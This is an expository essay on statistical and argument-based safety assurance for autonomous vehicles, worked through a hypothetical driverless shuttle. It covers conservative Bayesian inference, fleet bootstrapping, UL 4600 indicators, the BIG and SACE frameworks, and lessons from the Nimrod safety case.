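A Bayesian calculation can take account of what the maker knew before the test, which the 3/p rule leaves out. The assessor first states how probable each possible failure rate is (the prior), then revises those probabilities using the operating record. But a full prior requires a probability for every conceivable rate, and nobody can justify that much detail, so assessors tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve. When the record contains few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on that choice.

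Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks for less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the mathematics finds the least favourable prior that agrees with it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars with three inputs:

- ε, the failure rate that the engineers aimed for, such as a hundredth of the human rate
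- θ, the assessor's confidence before road testing that the car achieves ε
- a floor below which no car's failure rate can go, because tyres burst and engines fail.

Suppose θ is 90 per cent, the car has no fatal accidents in n miles, and the assessor wants to know how probable it is that the true rate is at most p. The worst prior puts all its weight on two points. The doubtful 10 per cent goes just above p, since a car with a much higher rate would probably have killed somebody already, while one below p would satisfy the claim. The other 90 per cent goes at ε, the least favourable place the assessor's belief allows. The probability that the claim is true is then at least

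θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For a car that has to match human drivers, and whose engineers aimed to make it a hundred times better, this method needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95 per cent confidence, while the RAND method needs 275 million. If the assessor starts with only 10 per cent confidence that the engineers met their goal, this method needs 476 million. Good evidence from before the road test therefore reduces the miles required, and a lack of it increases them. However long the record, the method never supports a claim stricter than the engineers' goal, ε, because the assessor gave no reason to believe one.

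A single death sharply raises the mileage needed to support a claim of about four deaths per billion miles, to 3.9 billion miles. An assessor who had treated all rates as equally plausible would need 1.15 billion. After a death, the least favourable prior puts the hopeful 90 per cent of the probability at the floor rate, where a death is almost impossible, so observing one removes nearly all of that probability.

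Zhao and colleagues conclude that some targets will stay too high to verify in practice, and that CBI is most useful when a simple safety subsystem, checked by conventional methods, gives good reason for the prior confidence. It also works well for modest targets. For example, an assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence in a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to support a claim of one in 1,000. They also warn that the worst prior for one question is not the worst for another, so an assessor who reuses it may mistake an optimistic answer for a cautious one.

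The shuttle's maker would gain less than the car's. It has already accepted 5 × 10⁻⁸ strikes per hour on people who step out too close for any brake to prevent a collision. That is half the limit, so it cannot aim for a lower rate. With 90 per cent prior confidence in that goal, the formula gives about 15 million hours, or five years for 1,000 buses. This is half the original figure but still far too long to wait before opening the service.

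### Bootstrapping from a small fleet

A town deciding whether to run the shuttle next year needs to know whether anybody is likely to be hit that year, not the shuttle's lifetime strike rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, base their method on this smaller question. A little prior confidence justifies a little operation, whose safe record justifies more operation, and so on.

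In the simplest version, the assessor starts with some probability that the system has no dangerous design fault, but doesn't know how often it would fail if it had one. A very high failure rate would already have caused failures, and a very low one will not cause any soon, so the worst case lies in between. This worst-case rate changes as the operating record grows, so the amounts of past and future operation affect the result only through their ratio. The table gives the prior confidence the assessor needs that the system has no such fault.

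| Future operation, as a multiple of past safe operation | For 90% confidence in no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 94% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, a system that has run without failure has a 50 per cent chance of doing so for the same length of time again. That chance rises to 95 per cent if the assessor is already 82 per cent sure, before seeing the operating record, that the system has no dangerous faults. In the last row, the record adds almost nothing to the confidence the assessor must already have.

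A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. Bishop and colleagues give the example of five industrial vehicles that run safely for two years, a total of 120 vehicle-months. If the assessor's prior confidence allows five times as much future operation as past operation, the allowance is 600 vehicle-months, enough for five vehicles to run for ten years. If the factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the allowance covers only about ten months, although each safe month extends it. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the margin above 15 months.

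Their example for ordinary roads is more tentative. The assessor is 80 per cent confident that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants to keep the chance of an accident in each test period below 10 per cent, so the third row of the table applies. One car runs in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 vehicle-months justify another 39, or a little over four months for nine cars.

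Bishop and colleagues consider the 2022 method suitable for the whole life of a vehicle in a mine or factory, where the surroundings are controlled and a simple safety monitor might be faultless. For cars on public roads, they recommend it only for the early period. A large enough fleet will have accidents even if it is as safe as its maker claims, and a single accident destroys all the confidence the method has built up. Losing that confidence is sensible when the accident comes very early, because a safe system would hardly ever have one then. After a later accident, the assessor has to decide whether a good system was unlucky or a bad one had been lucky until then, and the method provides no way to tell.

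### The doubt that remains after certification

Every version of the method starts from the assessor's confidence before operation. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) argue that certifiers of conventional systems should state this confidence too, because even a careful safety argument is sometimes wrong. Their examples include the Boeing 737 MAX. The 2022 paper gives older examples, including the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

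They give an upper bound on the probability of an accident the next time a new system is called on:

pL·qL + (1 − pL)·qH.

- qL is the low probability of failure on demand (pfd) that the safety argument claims.
- pL is the probability that this claim is true.
- qH is the highest pfd that the assessor considers possible if the claim is false.

Suppose a manufacturer claims one catastrophic failure in a billion flights. The assessor is 99 per cent sure the claim is true, and knows that if it is false, the aircraft will still fail at most once in 1,000 flights. The probability of catastrophic failure on a flight is then at most 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 100,000. This bound is ten thousand times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt. If the assessor were equally sure of a claim of one failure in a trillion flights, the bound would still be about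 1 in 100,000.

The figure is a worst case, and the aircraft may well be as safe as claimed. How seriously to take the figure depends on how often past claims have been wrong, and by how much. Bishop and colleagues think wrong claims have usually not been dangerously wrong, but they call for studies of each industry's history to check this. Until someone does those studies, pL and qH remain matters of judgement.

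The bound falls as the system operates safely, because a high qH becomes harder to believe and the claim becomes more probable. The method for calculating this comes from *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). In the 2024 paper's second example, an assessor is 80 per cent confident in a pfd of at most 1 in 100,000, and the bound falls to 1 in 10,000 after 1,000 safe demands.

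The example can be reworked with a formula that Zhao and colleagues quote. With probability 0.8 the pfd is qL, and with probability 0.2 it is some higher value q. After n safe demands, each possibility keeps a weight proportional to its chance of producing that record. The average pfd is then highest when q exceeds qL by about 1.08/n, and for small probabilities the bound simplifies to

qL + 0.0845/n.

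The number 0.0845 depends only on the 80 per cent confidence. With qL at 10⁻⁵, the bound reaches 10⁻⁴ after about 940 demands, close to the paper's round figure. With 99 per cent confidence, the number falls to 0.0037 and the bound reaches 10⁻⁴ after about 41 demands.

| Claimed pfd | Confidence in the claim | Bound after 1,000 safe demands | Bound after 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80% | 9.5 in 100,000 | 1.0 in 100,000 |
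| 1 in 10 million | 80% | 8.5 in 100,000 | 0.02 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 1.4 in 100,000 | 1.0 in 100,000 |

Proving a claim a hundred times stricter lowers the early bound by only about a tenth, because qL is a small part of the sum until there are thousands of demands. Extra confidence in the original claim lowers the bound to about a seventh of its value. A maker with money for one more year of analysis should therefore look for mistakes in its existing argument before trying to prove a stricter claim.

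The other way to reduce early risk is to add a fallback claim, a modest one that probably holds even if the main claim is false. In their conference slides, Bishop and colleagues give the example of a new aircraft type, with 90 per cent confidence in the claim that its accident probability is one in a million per flight. If nothing is known about the accident probability when that claim is false, qH is 1 and the bound for the first flight is about 1 in 10. A separate argument that the aircraft fails at most once in 1,000 flights, even if the main claim is false, would reduce the bound to about 1 in 10,000. The arguments for the shuttle's guard and its learned component can support each other in the same way, as long as they do not share weak points.

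### Who bears the early risk

An objection associated with Philip Koopman, the vehicle safety specialist, is that bootstrapping exposes the first users to more risk than later ones. The bound supports this objection. In the 80 per cent example, the worst-case risk to someone present at the thousandth demand is about nine times the risk to someone present at the millionth. Starting with a small fleet limits the number of people who get hurt, but it doesn't reduce the risk to someone who lives on the first route. Pedestrians also can't avoid the risk the way passengers can, by declining to board a new bus.

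A town can reduce the risk at the start by keeping the buses at 10 km/h or putting a supervisor on board, though a supervisor may not be much protection, as the distracted operator in Uber's test car showed. These precautions also weaken the evidence. A year without a collision at 10 km/h is weak evidence that a bus is safe at 20, and if a supervisor took over in difficult moments, the record partly reflects the supervisor's performance. The bus operator can recover some of the lost evidence by replaying each takeover in simulation to find out what the bus would have done, but somebody then has to justify relying on the simulation.

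The objection does not show that bootstrapping is worse than the alternatives. Any new system has first users, and releasing one at full scale on the basis of a safety argument exposes many more people to the same uncertainty. But the objection does mean that the first town should know the early figure as well as the claimed one when it decides.

### Updates and new surroundings

All these calculations assume that the future resembles the past. Bishop and colleagues expect this to hold in a mine, where operators avoid changing anything critical. But makers of driverless cars update their software often, and the roads change too. Driving in summer is poor evidence of how a car will perform in winter, and one test vehicle cannot cover all the regions where a later fleet will run.

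A maker can still use the old version's record if it has good reason to think the new version is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues calculated how strong that reason must be. Their car had driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95 per cent confidence that it matched human drivers, and then received an update. If the assessor is certain the update did no harm, the new version needs no further miles. At 99 per cent certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. The same figures apply if the software stays the same but the car moves to a new city whose roads are probably no harder.

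Zhao and colleagues explain why the last figure makes the maker seem, absurdly, better off ignoring the old version. The assessor also had 90 per cent confidence that the old version met its engineers' goal, but has no such direct confidence in the new version, only a belief about how it compares with the old one. The engineers should justify their goal afresh for every update if they can, but for a retrained neural network that may mean repeating most of the work.

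Some developers cite a falling trend in disengagements, when control passes from the car to its human driver, as evidence of safety. Zhao and colleagues advise against this. Nervous drivers take over when there is no danger, while trusting drivers miss real danger, and drivers become more trusting as the cars improve. An improving trend over many versions also does not show that the latest version is better than the one before, which is the only comparison that matters to the people now on the road.

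### One failure rate or several

Another criticism comes from City St George's, University of London, where much of the work on CBI was done. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) objects that using a single accident rate treats all miles as alike. He proposes a multivariate model that gives each operating condition its own accident rate and tracks how often the vehicle meets each condition.

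His main example has five conditions, and the assessor expects 10 per cent of miles to fall in the most dangerous one. The assessor is initially 82 per cent confident that the overall rate is at most 3 accidents per 1,000 miles. After five cars drive a total of 500 miles without an accident, CBI raises this confidence to 93 per cent, but the multivariate model lowers it to 76 per cent.

This is because 127 of the 500 miles were in the most dangerous condition. The model therefore raises the expected share of such miles from the assessor's 10 per cent to about 23 per cent. The estimated accident rate falls in every condition, but the average over all conditions rises from about 2.3 to 2.45 per 1,000 miles because the most dangerous condition now has more weight.

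This is a weakness of single-rate models, and the shuttle has the same problem beside the weekly market. But the fall to 76 per cent depends on treating the test miles as a guide to future use. If the maker deliberately sent its cars into difficult conditions, the share of test miles driven in those conditions is no guide to their share in service. If that share stays at the original 10 per cent, the average in Popov's example falls to about 2.0, and the accident-free miles are good news after all. Popov calls his examples contrived, and his model assumes, probably too strictly, that a safe record in one condition is no evidence of safety in the others.

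CBI does not always give higher confidence than the multivariate model. When Popov added two accidents to the 500 miles, the CBI confidence that the rate was at most 2 per 1,000 fell to about 3 in 100,000, while the multivariate model still gave 34 per cent. CBI guarantees caution about the prior within a model that has one constant rate, but it offers no protection if that model is wrong. Whatever formula an operator uses, it should therefore record its hours by condition, so that an assessor can see whether hours in easy conditions make up most of the record.

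### The shuttle's staged deployment

The maker has driven the guarded shuttle, with its rule for carrier bags, for 30,000 supervised hours in which neither the guard nor the supervisor had to save anybody. After adding up the doubts about the guard, the bag rule and the street survey, an assessor is 80 per cent confident that the strike rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. The authorities want the chance of a strike in each one-year stage to stay at about 10 per cent or less. They let each stage run for twice the total hours of safe operation before it, and each shuttle runs 3,000 hours a year.

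| Stage | Buses | Safe hours beforehand | Hours in the stage | Bound on the strike rate at the start | Bound on the chance of a strike during the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 29 times the claim | 9% |
| 2 | 60 | 90,000 | 180,000 | 10 times the claim | 10% |
| 3 | 180 | 270,000 | 540,000 | 4 times the claim | 13% |

In each stage, the assessor's doubt about the claim contributes about 8 percentage points to the last column. The rest comes from the strikes that the claim allows, which become more likely as the fleet grows. The third stage exceeds the limit, so the operator would have to expand more slowly. With 1,000 buses, each year there would be a 26 per cent chance of a strike even if the claim were exactly true. At that size, the authorities can no longer ask for a year without strikes and have to judge the fleet by its measured strike rate.

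The argument for the second stage might look like this:

- Claim: if 60 buses run for a year within the ODD, the chance that any of them strikes a pedestrian is at most about 10 per cent.
  - Subclaim A: before service began, there was good reason for 80 per cent confidence in a rate of at most 10⁻⁷ per hour.
    - Evidence: the assurance cases for the guard and the learned component, and a study of how often similar claims have proved false.
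  - Subclaim B: the buses have run for 90,000 hours without striking anybody.
    - Evidence: the buses' own recordings, checked against police and hospital records.
  - Subclaim C: the coming year's driving will be no more dangerous than the driving so far.
    - Evidence: hours by season, light, weather and crowding, and surveys of any new routes.
  - Subclaim D: no update makes the bus less safe.
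    - Evidence: a freeze on changes to the software during each stage, and a comparison of versions before the next.
  - Subclaim E: the operator will stop all the buses after a strike.
    - Evidence: a written rule, and drills that show how quickly the fleet halts.

Subclaim E is justifiably strict, because a fleet that exactly met its claim would have less than a 2 per cent chance of a strike in the second stage. A strike would therefore be strong evidence that the claim is false.

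Subclaim C becomes harder to support as the fleet grows. One town does not need 60 buses between its station and its hospital, so most of the new ones will run elsewhere, past other schools and markets. The first town's 90,000 hours are evidence about a second town only if someone can show that the second town's streets are no more dangerous. If only the second town has a tram line, the record includes no hours with passengers hurrying across the road to catch a tram. The operator would then have to start there with a few supervised buses instead of the 40 that the table allows it to add.

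## The view that the whole system must be argued for and the argument kept under revision

The second town's tram line casts doubt on the shuttle's safety claim even though nothing on the shuttle has changed. Supporters of the fourth view consider this normal, because they hold that safety is a property of the vehicle together with its streets, its passengers, the people around it and the organisation that runs it. They therefore want an assurance case that covers all of these and that somebody keeps revising for as long as the shuttle runs. Guards, tested components and staged fleets are each only part of such a case.

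### Why an argument made before deployment cannot be final

A component can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The camera works only if it can pick up a worker's body heat, so the maker may have to restrict what people wear. If the factory later buys thicker jackets, the safety claim may fail even though the camera hasn't changed. Adler and Klaes add that learned components generally misclassify between one input in ten and one in 1,000 on common tasks. The strictest class of safety function is allowed to fail only once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, so the rest of the system has to compensate for the component's errors.

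Settings also change, sometimes because of the new system itself. Once people learn that the shuttle always stops for them, some may step in front of it more readily than they would a bus with a driver. No survey done before the service opens can measure this. Koopman (2024) points out that the usual definition of a safety case assumes a given environment, and asks what happens if nobody can know that environment in full.

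If the claim depends on the setting, and the setting will change in ways nobody can list, an argument made before deployment can at most justify starting the service. To justify continuing it, somebody has to keep checking that the argument still holds. Topcu and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their workshops, describing assurance as "context-dependent and not once-and-for-all".

### The BIG argument

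The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, by Habli and colleagues at York, is a template for a safety case of this breadth.

- A balanced argument treats safety alongside other ethical aims, such as privacy and fairness, and justifies the trade-offs openly. Cameras on every lamp post would help the shuttle to see round corners, but they would also record where the residents go.
- An integrated argument connects the ethical, social and technical claims, so that a reviewer can trace a risk to a person down to a requirement on the training data and back up again.
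- A grounded argument keeps the established habits of safety engineering, such as deriving requirements from hazards and matching the effort to the risk. *The Safety of Autonomy* mentions another, the search for single points of failure, which would have applied to the one sensor behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

The argument has three levels. The top level is the ethical claim that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's freedom are shared fairly among everyone affected. The maker has to show, among other things, that no group bears only risk. On the shuttle's route, such a group could be the residents who walk along the road every day and never ride the bus. The middle level is the argument that the whole system is safe in its setting. The bottom level is the argument that each learned component meets the requirements that the system places on it. Habli and colleagues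 use AMLAS for this level.

One of their examples is a system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system, trained by trial and reward, recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change in dose can harm the patient, so the researchers counted how often the dose changed by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute from one step to the next.

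| Who or what chose the dose | Large changes, out of 2,160 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| The original system | 756 | 35% |
| The retrained system | 170 | 8% |

Before retraining, the researchers added a penalty to the training formula. The penalty was zero for dose changes up to 0.75 and grew with any excess above that. They also gave the system the relative change in dose as an input. A reviewer can therefore trace the penalty back to a hazard that doctors recognise.

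The result does not show that the retrained system is safe. The system still makes almost three times as many large changes as the clinicians, and the comparison counts changes in dose, not harm to patients. The hospital would have to address the remaining 170 at the level of the whole system, perhaps by asking a doctor to confirm each large change. That remedy would depend on an ethical claim, because a doctor who feels unable to overrule the system offers little protection.

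### SACE: from the operating context to safe behaviour

For the middle level, Habli and colleagues use SACE. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the method into eight stages. The first describes the operating context: what the system does without human control, where it does it, and the scenarios it may meet there. In one of the guidance's examples, a shuttle bus in a pedestrianised area, designers who list only "people" may miss differences between children and adults that affect safety, but dividing everything too finely creates too many combinations to analyse.

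In the second stage, engineers find each point at which the system has to make a decision. They combine what is really there with what the system believes and what it might do. For the shuttle on a clear stretch of road, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Person ahead? | Shuttle believes there is? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stop | Safe, but may block the road |
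| Yes | Yes | Keep going | Collision |
| Yes | No | Keep going | Collision |
| No | Yes | Stop | A car may run into the back of the bus |
| No | No | Keep going | Safe |

Engineers then write each hazardous scenario as a situation, a state of the world and a decision. For example, the shuttle is following its route, a person is in its path, and the shuttle keeps going. The engineers leave out the shuttle's estimate of the state of the world, because a wrong estimate is only one possible cause of the decision. This helps with an opaque component, because they can list its dangerous decisions without knowing why it would make them.

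The third stage produces a "safe operating concept", which states how the system must behave to keep those scenarios tolerable. One requirement for the shuttle might be to stop at least a metre short of anyone in its path. The concept can also include reduced operating domains, such as a limit of 10 km/h when one scanner has failed. Stages four to six carry the requirements down through the design and check for new failures it introduces. Stage eight verifies the result.

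Stage seven covers operation outside the stated context. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, asks who or what handles this when there is no driver. For example, the shuttle's maker has to show that the bus recognises fog and can get its passengers to a safe stop.

Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street, so they also want systems that can adapt safely to unplanned events. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as a method for "complex but known" domains, a description that fits a fixed route better than a whole city. SACE assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. It covers only the work done before deployment, so keeping the safety case true afterwards requires other tools.

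### How operators keep a case current

The American standard UL 4600 covers driverless cars and similar products. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a claim-based safety case that covers essentially everything that matters for safety, including the driving functions, maintenance, incidents, data networks, encounters with emergency crews and departures from the ODD. Each topic has prompts that the maker has to consider. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) lists their grades as mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and pitfall. Covering all the prompts doesn't guarantee a good case, since the scope published by ANSI, the American standards institute, describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

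UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements taken in operation, each with a threshold that shows when a claim in the safety case may be false. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes these from ordinary measures of performance. Smooth cornering is pleasant for passengers but may have little to do with crashes, so it is an SPI only if a safety claim depends on it. Some SPIs count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Others count possible early signs of harm, such as pedestrians that one sensor missed but another detected.

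In a dynamic assurance case, engineers connect the claims to such measurements and to the current design, and revise the argument when either changes. Rushby and Bloomfield (2021) propose a similar approach, continuous and incremental assurance, in *Assurance 2.0*. *ACCESS* (2024) describes a way to develop a whole system around an evolving case and applies it to an underwater vehicle, using mathematical proofs about a model of the vehicle's safety controller as evidence. Such evidence is easy to renew because a computer can repeat a proof each time the controller changes, whereas a survey of how people cross a street needs human observers every time.

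Somebody also has to be responsible for the revisions. This is a concern of open systems dependability, an approach developed in Japan for systems whose boundaries and surroundings keep changing. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) apply it to driverless vehicles in *TIGARS*, a report from a British and Japanese project. They argue that before these vehicles enter service, people need confidence in how the vehicles will adapt to later changes, so the process of change needs assurance too. They also want regulators to encourage makers and operators to share information and take part in open evaluation.

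For the shuttle, this could mean a written agreement made before the first passenger boards. It would list who reports changes to the road, who may update the software, who can stop the fleet, and who explains a failure to the public. If the town then moved a school gate without telling the operator, everyone would know who should have reported the change.

The shuttle's case might now look like this, with the earlier arguments inside it:

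- Claim 1: the shuttle's benefits and remaining risks fall fairly on passengers, pedestrians and residents.
  - Evidence: passenger surveys, and meetings with people who live on the route.
  - Claim 2: throughout its service life, the shuttle strikes a pedestrian at most once in ten million operating hours.
    - Claim 3: within the ODD, people step out too late for the bus to stop no more often than the maker assumed.
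      - Evidence: the street survey.
      - Indicator: how often a pedestrian comes within a metre of the front of the moving bus.
    - Claim 4: within the ODD, the guard and the learned component meet their requirements.
      - Evidence: their own assurance cases.
      - Indicators: failed scanner self-tests, and the share of people whom the scanners measure as less than 40 centimetres high and wide.
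    - Claim 5: when conditions leave the ODD, the shuttle recognises this and stops safely.
      - Evidence: tests in fog and snow.
      - Indicator: minutes driven in fog or snow before the service halts.

### A one-metre gap as an indicator

The indicator under claim 3 needs a threshold. The maker has allowed 5 × 10⁻⁸ strikes per hour on people who step out too late for any brake to help. Suppose it estimates, from trials with dummies and from simulation, that the bus hits one in 10,000 of the people who come within a metre of its front while it is moving. The rest step back or hurry across. The bus then stays within the allowance if such encounters happen no more than 5 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or once in 2,000 hours.

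The first 20 buses together drive about 5,000 hours a month. At the limit, they would have 2.5 close encounters a month on average. Because the number would vary by chance, the operator sets the threshold at six. A fleet exactly at the limit would reach six in about 4 per cent of months, causing a false alarm roughly once in two years.

If a school opened a second gate on the route and close encounters rose to four times the limit, the operator would expect ten a month, with a 93 per cent chance of crossing the threshold in the first month. Waiting for strikes would take far longer, because even at four times the allowance the 20 buses would strike somebody in this way only once in about 83 years.

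The scanners log everything that comes within a metre, and a person watches each recording to decide whether it shows a pedestrian, so the count does not depend on the learned component. The recordings also show which claim is in doubt. If the children stepped out too late for the bus to keep its distance, claim 3 is in doubt, and the operator should slow the buses near the gate and repeat the street survey. If a child was in the path early enough for the guard to brake in time, but it did not, claim 4 is in doubt. One such recording is enough to stop the fleet, because the guard is supposed never to fail this way.

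The one-in-10,000 figure is the weakest number because the maker cannot check it against real strikes, of which there should be almost none. If the bus hits one in 1,000 of the people who come that close, a fleet at the limit would be striking people at ten times the allowed rate without triggering the indicator.

### Causal models and reflective assurance

The operator did not expect the new school gate. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) hope to make such surprises less likely. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, written for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, they recommend causal models of the system and its environment. They argue that engineers could use these models to make more rigorous statements about whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent.

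A causal model shows which conditions cause which others. On the shuttle's route, for instance, the weekly market brings crowds, which push people off the pavement, and traders' vans, which hide people from the bus. Rain makes the road slippery, which lengthens the stopping distance. Each of these chains can end with the bus hitting someone, and engineers can check whether some requirement breaks it. The rule to slow down beside parked vehicles deals with the vans, and a braking distance set for wet roads deals with the rain. But no requirement covers a crowd on a stretch without railings or vans, so the requirements are incomplete.

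The town could draw the wrong conclusion from statistics alone. If most close encounters happened near vans, it might ban the vans and then find that the crowds still spilled into the road.

The check covers only what is on the map, so a tram line that nobody drew will be missing from the analysis. Burton and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will always remain because the system and its environment are so complex. They therefore call for a "reflective" process, in which engineers repeatedly examine their own argument and make clear how strong each claim is. For example, the shuttle's maker might publish its strike rate and note that it has no data on crowds leaving evening concerts. Burton and colleagues claim only that the whole framework may go some way towards closing the gap between AI-based systems and conventional ones.

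### Justifying the first deployment

Critics can object that a promise to revise the argument does nothing for a person harmed in the system's first week of use. The promise might even tempt a maker to start with a weak argument and let the public find the gaps.

In the TIGARS report, Bloomfield and colleagues require an assurance case to show separately that the system is trustworthy enough to deploy and that it will remain so as conditions change. Later revisions therefore do not excuse a weak initial argument. Nolte and colleagues add that doubt about a safety claim amounts to a residual risk, which the maker must show to be acceptable by society's standards. On this view, the maker needs a good argument at deployment but does not have to claim that it will hold indefinitely.

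Revision can limit the harm that a false claim does, but it cannot make the claim likely to be true at the start. Suppose that the shuttle's claim is false and the buses really strike somebody once in 100,000 hours. The 20 buses drive 60,000 hours in their first year, so the chance of at least one strike in that year is 45 per cent. If an indicator reveals the problem and stops the fleet after three months, the chance falls to 14 per cent, which is still a high risk for the people on the route. Initial confidence in the claim therefore has to come from guards, from tests of the component or from bootstrapping with a small fleet.

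### Rare events and silent indicators

The one-metre indicator works because close encounters are thousands of times more common than strikes. Some dangers have no such common precursor. One example is a half-hidden child whom the learned component might mistake for a carrier bag. At the rates assumed earlier, 20 buses would meet such a child only about once in eight years. An indicator that depended on those meetings would record nothing for most of that time, and the operator might mistake the lack of events for evidence of safety.

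The component's mistakes are also hard to count in service. Habli and colleagues note that an image classifier's performance is difficult to assess during operation because there is usually no known correct answer to compare its output with.

Supporters reply that an operator should monitor the assumptions behind a claim as well as its outcomes. The argument about carrier bags assumes that at most one person in 10,000 looks small enough to be mistaken for a bag. The 20 buses meet about 120,000 people a year, so their scanners should record at most about 12 who look that small. If such people are five times as common, the scanners will record about five a month, and the operator will discover the error within a few months. It still won't know how often the component mislabels these people, but it will know that the published argument is wrong and can withdraw the rule that lets the bus drive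 through bags.

This reply covers only assumptions that somebody wrote down. For the others, the operator has to look for events that do not fit the case, such as emergency stops that no listed scenario explains. Such events may reveal an unknown hazard before it hurts anyone, but nobody can say how often they will.

### Breadth and rigour

Arguing for everything from fairness to network weights leaves less time for each part. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that narrow studies, such as one on how robustly a network detects pedestrians, can give stronger and more detailed evidence. They also say there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements, and that the field urgently needs worked cases from real systems. Nobody has yet published enough such cases to show whether broad cases find more problems than narrow ones.

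The best reply is that accidents often begin outside the part that engineers examined most rigorously. A safety case limited to the software would have left out the reaction times of the Boeing 737 MAX's pilots and the distraction of the operator in Uber's self-driving car.

Different teams can also examine different parts of the system, and to different depths. Adler and Klaes propose modular cases, in which each component's supplier states its guarantees and assumptions. The maker of the whole system then checks that every assumption is either guaranteed by another component or written into the conditions of use. A specialist can examine the shuttle's guard by mathematical proof while someone else examines the street survey. The danger is then greatest where the modules meet, for example if the guard's designers assume dry brakes and the maintenance team does not know it.

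The word "balanced" also creates a risk, because a maker whose buses strike people more often than promised could argue that this is a fair trade for the patients who now reach the hospital on time. The town can protect itself by setting the strike limit before it considers the benefits, and by treating any later request to relax that limit as a new decision, made with the people who walk along the route present.

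## Whether an assurance case deserves the confidence placed in it

Results take the form of assurance cases in all four views, so it matters whether that form can be trusted. An assurance case can look complete and have every required signature while being wrong about the danger that kills people. Critics have documented this in a fatal accident and in the reasoning of published safety cases. The most developed reply is Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter method of writing and challenging a case.

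### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Escaping fuel had most probably reached a very hot air pipe in the lower fuselage. The pipe dated from about 1969 and the permanent refuelling equipment from about 1989, so the danger had existed for years.

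*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had compiled the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, at a cost of £400,000 according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. According to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the fire hazard that later destroyed the aircraft, but gave the impression that it had finished the work. The ministry's team then classed that hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

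Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, 30 safe years alone give only about even odds of another 30. The aircraft's record was also a poor guide to its future, because it was ageing and the air force had used it more heavily since the late 1990s.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, added that nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrod at its base had helped to write its safety case, and that very few knew it existed. He listed twelve common faults of military safety cases, including excessive length, equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards, and audits that checked the procedure but ignored the content. He had seen argument diagrams yards long. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*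 uses the term "paperwork culture" for workplaces where people write elaborate safety arguments but do little to make the system safe.

Even so, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended keeping them short, giving front-line staff a major part in writing them and renaming them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. The Nimrod's fatal hazard was still listed as open, where careful readers could have found it, but a structured argument offers no protection if the people who approve it do not read it.

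### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). She defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who have to argue for a conclusion tend to notice evidence that supports it and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. For example, an engineer writing the shuttle's safety case may give a page to 30,000 successful test scenes and a footnote to one puzzling recording.

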